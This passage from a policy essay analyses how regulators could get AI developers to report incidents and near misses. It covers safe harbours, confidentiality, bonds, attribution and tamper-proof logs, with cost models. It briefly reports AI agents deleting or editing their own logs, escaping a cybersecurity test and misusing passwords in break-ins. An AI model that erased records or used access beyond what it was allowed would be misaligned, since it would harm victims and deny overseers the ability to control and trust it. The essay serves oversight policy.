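The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Any investigator that needs an invitation will face this pressure. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyze training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause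 investigations*. GovAI would make independent investigation compulsory for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. An investigator with legal powers could choose the dates and ask about the staff.

### Tracing agents and keeping records

GovAI also recommends more reliable attribution, meaning better ways to tell whose agent did something. Suppose the haulage firm has a 25% chance of noticing that a login was suspicious and, if it does, an 8% chance of tracing it to the developer. The break-in then has a 2% chance of being exposed. If agents carried a reliable identifier that raised the chance of tracing them to 80%, the chance of exposure would rise to 20%, even if the firm watched its logins no more closely.

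An agent that misuses passwords may also drop an identifier that it attaches to its own requests, so it would be safer for the developer's network equipment to sign every outgoing request. Even then, investigators can trace a request to the wrong party. During the Hugging Face attack, agents ran code on a machine rented from the cloud company Modal by a customer who had been hacked. Checking that customer's identity would have led investigators to another victim.

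Compulsory records help when a failure can be traced to the right company. GovAI wants regulators to specify what data developers must preserve. The METR investigation found that some agents tried to delete or edit the logs they could reach, and that parts of their transcripts disappeared when systems restarted. The main record should therefore be somewhere agents can't write to.

A company's managers might alter the record too. To guard against this, the company could send the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's logs, a short code that reveals nothing about their contents but would no longer match if anybody changed them. The regulator could then check years later that a log was the original. It couldn't tell from the fingerprint whether the company had logged everything, so it would still need to compare the log with other records, as METR did.

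### Bought silence, false alarms and trade secrets

Companies can use contracts to undo much of this. In the game with the $3 million reward, the developer could offer the chain $1.5 million to keep quiet. That is more than the $1 million the chain could make by reporting alone, and less than the $2 million the developer's own report would cost it. A larger reward paid out of the other company's fine wouldn't help, because it only moves money between the two companies, which still have more money in total if neither reports.

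The bargain is fragile because the chain could take the money and report anyway. A law can keep it fragile by voiding any contract that forbids a party from talking to the regulator, but this won't stop a developer from offering a loyal customer a discount every year. Employers can buy silence in a similar way, and Angelucci and Han note that companies often have considerable freedom to cover their employees' penalties.

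More witnesses also mean more false reports. A rival might accuse a developer to cause trouble, and an honest customer might mistake a human intruder for an AI agent. If a regulator received 1,000 tips a year, 50 of them true, and each cost $50,000 to investigate, it would spend $1 million for every real incident it confirmed. It could reduce that cost by first asking for details it can check, such as the time and network address of a suspicious login, and by penalising only deliberate falsehoods.

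Developers reasonably object that outsiders may learn trade secrets. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning in full but allowed them to publish only thirty verbatim snippets, and could remove any other non-public information. In return, the published report opens with a statement about whether the redactions hid anything important to its conclusions. This compromise is sensible for the public version, but trade secrecy is a poor reason to keep the same material from a regulator, which can read it in confidence.

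None of these witnesses helps much with a near miss that left no trace outside the company. The only sources then are the engineers and the agent's log, and the log may exist only if somebody required the company to keep it.

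## What can a regulator promise a company that reports, and can it keep the promise?

A regulator can promise a company a lower fine, secrecy, protection in court, a recipient that cannot punish it, and useful information in return. Secrecy is usually the most valuable of these, but it is hard to guarantee because courts, legislators and later officials can undo it. Once it has the report, the regulator may itself gain by punishing the company or publishing what it learned, and a company that expects this will stay silent.

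A "safe harbour" is a legal promise that a report made in good faith will not count against the reporter in stated ways. In 2024 Kolt and colleagues suggested safe harbours modelled on those in environmental and financial regulation. In September 2026 GovAI recommended that governments pilot them to encourage candid, early reporting.

### What each promise changes

The value of a promise depends on which term of the reporting condition, r + qD ≤ p(s + D), it changes. Suppose the hypothetical company that would lose $30 million if an incident became public, and that sees a 20% chance of a hidden incident coming out, would lose $12 million of that to lawsuits. Suppose also that half of all reports become public, and that the fine is $1 million whether the company reports the incident or is caught hiding it. On average, reporting then costs the company $16 million and hiding the incident costs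 it $6.2 million. The table shows the separate effects of each promise and of a refundable bond.

| Promise or measure | Term it changes | Average cost of reporting | Average cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $16 million | $6.2 million |
| No fine for reported incidents | r | $15 million | $6.2 million |
| Nine in ten reports stay confidential | q | $4 million | $6.2 million |
| No lawsuits over reported incidents | D, for those who report | $10 million | $6.2 million |
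| Courts can't use the report as evidence, which saves $3 million | D, for those who report | $14.5 million | $6.2 million |
| Safety information worth $2 million in return | Adds a gain, G | $14 million | $6.2 million |
| A $20 million bond, forfeited for concealment | s | $16 million | $10.2 million |

Secrecy is the only measure that by itself makes reporting cheaper than staying silent. A regulator that couldn't promise secrecy could instead waive the fine, bar lawsuits and require the bond. Together, these would lower the cost of reporting to $9 million and raise the cost of silence to $10.2 million. But few legislatures would vote to leave victims without compensation so that companies will admit harming them.

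Having a separate body receive reports makes a company more confident that r and q will be as low as the regulator says. This measure isn't in the table because it doesn't directly change any of the terms.

### How far does legal secrecy reach?

American aviation law contains one of the more developed guarantees. The statute, in GovInfo's *Limitation on disclosure of safety information*, forbids the FAA to release to the public safety reports that were submitted voluntarily and that no other law required. It also covers material that companies submit under one section of an aircraft certification law. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 49, §44735*, the ban also binds other federal agencies that get the reports from the FAA. The ban ends once the FAA has removed every detail likely to identify the sender, so the agency can publish the lessons. It doesn't limit accident investigators' powers.

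An AI regulator couldn't simply copy this law, because most of the protection depends on the report being voluntary. GovAI also wants governments to make companies report near misses. Under a copied statute, those reports would lose most of their protection once reporting became compulsory. The AI law would have to give compulsory reports the same secrecy.

A second aviation statute gives the regulator more discretion. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 49, §40123*, the statute protects voluntarily submitted information when the head of the FAA finds that disclosure would discourage people from reporting and that secrecy is consistent with the agency's safety duties. A company would want to see that finding before deciding whether to report.

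An exemption from public-records law stops a journalist from getting the report by asking the agency for it. It doesn't necessarily stop a court from ordering the company to hand over its own copy, or an official from leaking the report. Wei and Heim therefore advise lawmakers to settle in advance whether litigants can demand incident reports.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that six House members introduced in July 2026, would have the Commerce Department set up a confidential channel for incident reports within 180 days. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* describes a public-records exemption for the safety assessments that companies submit and their supporting material. Incident reports would need an equally explicit exemption, or a public-records request could expose them. The bill would also let states keep enforcing general laws, such as consumer protection laws, so a federal promise wouldn't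 bind a state attorney general. The House has referred the bill to two committees, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

A regulator could also promise anonymity. Kolt and colleagues would let the government see who filed a report but remove the company's name before other developers read it, though they concede that readers may still be able to work out who it was. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, counts roughly five frontier labs in the market. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands, but a report about hundreds of agents escaping from a large cybersecurity test could have come from only a handful of companies. Anonymity would work better for deployers, because there are far more of them.

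### Protection from lawsuits

Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law shielded the reports from litigants. Physicians may not act as they said they would, but the result fits other evidence that fear of liability is among the most common reasons for not reporting.

Barring the use of a report as evidence is very different from barring lawsuits. Even if the haulage firm couldn't use the developer's report in court, it would know from the report that there was something to look for, and it could still demand the agent's log and question the engineers. In the table, this protection therefore saves the company only $3 million of its $12 million in legal costs. Protecting the report also gives the company less reason to have its specialist report by telephone rather than in writing, a benefit the table doesn't include.

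Neither form helps much with near misses. Nobody was hurt, so there is little to sue over, and most of the harm to a company from disclosing one comes from the reactions of customers and investors, which the law can't control.

### Who should receive the reports?

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, pesticides, dams and healthcare, on seven features such as who receives the reports, how serious an event has to be to be reported, and what happens afterwards. Few systems combine learning with accountability, because the two goals usually call for opposite designs. A government that wants both may need more than one system. Agencies that can't punish anyone find it easier to win the trust of people who report. They are also less likely to avoid bad news than a regulator, which may prefer not to collect reports that reflect badly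 on its own work.

A trusted recipient isn't enough. The US railway regulator modelled a reporting scheme on aviation's, with NASA also receiving the reports, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought the scheme was ineffective. Pilots can report to NASA on their own, but the railway scheme needed companies to sign up, as a scheme for AI developers probably would. Wei and Heim add that aviation's other voluntary schemes rely on trade unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

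The FRONTIER Act wouldn't do much to separate the official who receives reports from the one who can act on them. Companies would report to an under secretary of commerce, whom the commerce secretary appoints, and the secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, a policy group, objects that the office receiving the reports would have no power to demand documents. That might make companies less afraid of the office, but it would have to rely on whatever they chose to send.

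In August 2026 an industry coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, proposed its own body to receive reports, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a confidential exchange that would analyse incidents and near misses, notify affected organisations and recommend defences. Members would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of data, four business days to tell the exchange about an incident, and 30 days to publish a preliminary report, with some allowance for security (Cybersecurity Dive).

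SAFE would not change existing legal duties, and a private body can't waive a fine or keep a document out of court. For any incident serious enough to need a public report, that report would also make q close to one. SAFE therefore suits incidents that would probably become public anyway, but it suits near misses only if they stay confidential.

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, objects in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that the proposal has no equivalent of NASA, a public body with neither enforcement powers nor a commercial interest. Under the proposal, governments would be "non-controlling observers". Accascina would keep reports confidential but make the lessons public by default, and would not let the company involved be the sole judge of whether publication is safe. That last rule is sensible because a company could easily claim that an embarrassing fact is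 dangerous to publish.

### Useful information in return

Companies that report may also want to learn from others, so Kolt and colleagues suggest sharing information only with companies that contribute it. Companies cooperate with America's transport accident investigators partly because those that take part in an investigation get access to its findings.

The leading developers already share some information with each other. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an agreement that its members signed in March 2025. It names Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members. They share vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes. The forum says the agreement led to concrete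 improvements at member companies in its first year, but gives no examples.

The forum argues that sharing breaks down when participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive position. It wants governments to ensure that sharing doesn't trigger a duty to report, and to leave most near misses to voluntary channels. It has a point, since a developer would tell its competitors less if it had to tell the regulator everything it told them. But the forum's members are the companies that a reporting duty would bind, and voluntary channels didn't alert any regulator to the escapes of May and June 2026 in time. Most of what the agreement lists is also relatively comfortable to share, since a developer can describe an attack on its model without admitting that its own staff ignored a warning.

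A rule could meet both concerns by stating that telling the forum about an event neither creates nor fulfils a duty to report it. A near miss that was reportable before the developer shared it would still be reportable afterwards.

### Bonds and rewards

Kolt and colleagues also propose something like a bond. Developers would pay a deposit before joining a voluntary reporting scheme and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith. In the reporting condition, a bond that a company forfeits for concealment adds to s. A fine may exceed what a company can pay, but a bond avoids this problem because the company has already handed over the money.

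Suppose the regulator charges nothing for reports and keeps 95% of them confidential. Reporting a near miss then costs the hypothetical company an average of $1.5 million, while staying silent costs an average of $620,000 if the chance of exposure is 2%. A $44 million bond would close the gap. If tying up money costs the company 5% a year, the bond costs it $2.2 million annually. A large developer could afford that, but a start-up might not be able to. In a voluntary scheme, the companies with the most to hide could also decline to join.

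It is also hard to tell when a company should get its bond back, because a company that reports nothing may have been careful or dishonest. The regulator could return the bond to companies that prove they kept and searched their logs, and confiscate it only after finding a concealed failure. Someone else should hold the bonds and decide disputes, since a regulator that kept forfeited bonds would profit from accusing companies of bad faith.

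Paying companies about $880,000 for each near miss they report would close the same gap. If 40 developers each reported ten a year, the payments would total $352 million annually. Companies would also have an incentive to report one incident as several near misses, or to stop preventing near misses. Paying only the cost of writing the report would be safer, but it would not offset the disclosure cost.

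### Why a regulator might break its word

The revelation principle assumes a regulator that keeps to its own rules, but a regulator that has promised leniency has a reason to break that promise once a serious report arrives. It already has the information, and punishing the company would bring in money and public credit. The harm would come later, when other companies stopped reporting.

How much the loss of future reports deters an agency from breaking its promise depends on who is deciding. Suppose a public punishment is worth $50 million to the agency, and a steady flow of reports is worth $10 million a year. Over ten years the reports are worth $100 million, so the agency does better by keeping its promise. But an official who expects to leave in two years would lose only $20 million of reports by breaking it.

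Companies can work this out too. Suppose the regulator promises no fine and keeps nine in ten reports confidential. Reporting an incident then costs the hypothetical company $3 million on average, against $6.2 million for silence. If the regulator breaks its promise, it publishes the report and fines the company $10 million for the failure, which makes the total loss $40 million. With k as the company's estimate of the chance that the regulator keeps its word, reporting is the cheaper choice only if

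3k + 40(1 − k) ≤ 6.2

so k has to be at least 91%. For a near miss, even if the regulator promised to keep 99 reports in 100 confidential, the company would have to be about 99% sure.

In the autumn of 2026, the White House gave companies little reason to be confident about how they would be treated if they reported. In October, days after Anthropic reported its model's visa applications, the Super Intelligence Force warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on the software company Emergent's news page, relies on one unnamed official. It says that in mid-November the task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents,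 and that officials told the agencies the existing standards for taking action might be discouraging companies from sharing information.

If that account is right, the November policy is the better one, but a company's lawyers would find it hard to rely on. It is advice to agencies, not a law, and it came about five weeks after the opposite message. It doesn't stop private lawsuits. It is unclear whether a company that reports in the eleventh month would keep its protection or lose it a month later. A promise to protect companies that report has to last as long as anyone can bring a case over what they reported. Reports filed under the pilots that GovAI recommends must likewise stay protected if the pilot ends.

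Earlier promises of secrecy have failed the people and companies that relied on them. A freedom of information law opened Danish pilots' reports to the public in 1997, and the FDA released about 20 years of device makers' summaries when it closed its hidden database. The FDA's release was good for patients, but a company reading about it would learn that a confidential report can become public decades later.

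Institutions can also disappear. The US government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, under an executive order, to investigate major cyberattacks. A departmental memo dissolved it in January 2025, while it was investigating the hacking of American telephone companies. *Congress moves at tech pace* compares the board with the NTSB, a transport accident investigator that Congress established by law and that has lasted about 60 years. A body created by statute is harder to abolish than one created by executive order, though a later Congress can still amend the statute.

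Several other measures would make a promise easier to believe. A recipient that destroys the reporter's name can't reveal it later under pressure. A law can let a company use the promise as a defence in court. This makes the company a reliable check on the regulator, because it knows at once if the regulator fines it despite the promise. The law should also state every exception, such as an immediate danger to life, in advance, because companies will see an unannounced exception as a broken promise.

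A regulator should not promise to leave its rules unchanged, since a main purpose of the reports is to find out which rules need changing. The reporting company can reasonably ask that new rules apply to its competitors too. If only the developer that admitted the haulage break-in had to retest its agents, the other nine would learn not to report their own failures.

### Does protection excuse negligence?

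Critics fear that safe harbours will shield careless companies, keep evidence from victims and reward companies that confess only because they are about to be caught. The Institute for Security and Technology relies on liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, to give other duties force. Justin Philip Flores, a reader replying to Accascina, doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after the summer's escapes. Flores also pointed out that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft on radar without the pilot's help, while AI regulators have no equivalent tool.

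There is good evidence that reporting can improve safety by holding companies to account. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari, which found that state laws requiring companies to report data breaches to attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly by deterring careless practices. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer complaints about breaches. Wei and Heim also describe manufacturers using confidential settlements and court orders to hide dangerous defects from the public, so the critics' worry about secrecy is well founded.

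The supporters' best evidence for protection concerns near misses, where Wei and Heim find a consensus that regulators shouldn't punish those who report themselves. Victims of a data breach may notice the theft and complain, but when an agent uses a stray password and leaves no trace, a strict regulator has no complaint to follow up. The two sides are therefore partly arguing about different events. Accountability works for failures that people outside the company can discover, so protection is most useful for the rest.

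The choice is harder when an AI system has done harm that only the company can trace to it, such as when a credit-scoring model marks down borrowers from certain postcodes. Leniency might be the only way for the regulator to learn of the harm, but the borrowers would have a strong claim to compensation. The regulator could waive its own fine for a company that came forward, but it shouldn't waive the borrowers' claims, even though some companies will then stay silent.

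### Which compromises would work?

The most promising compromise protects reports of near misses but not of harm. It takes nothing from victims, since a near miss has none, and the regulator's promise is easier to keep because the public is seldom angry about a disaster that didn't happen. Under this rule, OpenAI could have safely reported its agents' escapes in May and June 2026, but would have had no protection for reporting the break-in at Hugging Face in July. Reports of the escapes might have given a regulator time to act.

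The boundary between a near miss and a harm would cause disputes. The haulage break-in might count as a near miss or a small harm, and an apparent near miss can later turn out to have done damage. If a company lost its protection whenever that happened, it would delay reporting until it was sure there was no damage, which could take months. The protection should therefore depend on what the company knew when it reported.

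A regulator could also limit protection to prompt and complete reports. This would rule out most strategic confessions, particularly if the law also excluded events that the regulator or the victim already knew about. Anthropic's report on the visa applications would probably have qualified. OpenAI's report on the Medicare breach would not have been prompt enough, and its statement about Hugging Face came after the victim had announced the break-in.

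Making protection conditional on a complete report is riskier. First reports contain mistakes, and OpenAI's email about credentials may have contained one. If the hypothetical company saw even a 10% chance that the regulator would call its report incomplete and withdraw the protection, its confidence would fall to 90%, just below the 91% it needs. It is better to protect whatever the report describes, but nothing the company knowingly left out, and to let the company correct honest mistakes. A developer that reported the haulage break-in but concealed the spring episode would then be protected only for the break-in, which gives it a reason to report the spring episode too.

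A third compromise protects the report but not the underlying facts. Courts and enforcers couldn't use the developer's written account, but they could still use the agent's log, the engineers' chat and the haulage firm's server records. Victims would have the same evidence as they would without the report. But an enforcer who has read the report knows which log to ask for, so the developer gets little protection if the same officials receive reports and bring cases. Either a separate body should receive the reports, or the enforcer should have to show that its case began with another source, such as a complaint it had recorded before the report arrived.

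This compromise doesn't help a victim who doesn't know that anything happened. Somebody has to tell the haulage firm to change its password. For a near miss, the regulator could pass on the warning without naming the developer, which would keep q low. If the agent had copied the firm's customer records, the firm would need to know whose agent it was, and the developer would have to accept the risk of a lawsuit.

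GovAI's proposed pilots could show how much each protection matters, which Denmark's reform could not do because it introduced its protections all at once. A regulator could offer every developer immunity from fines for near misses in the first year and add protection from litigants in the second. It should judge the results by how many reports described events that no outsider could have discovered, since companies might have disclosed the others anyway.
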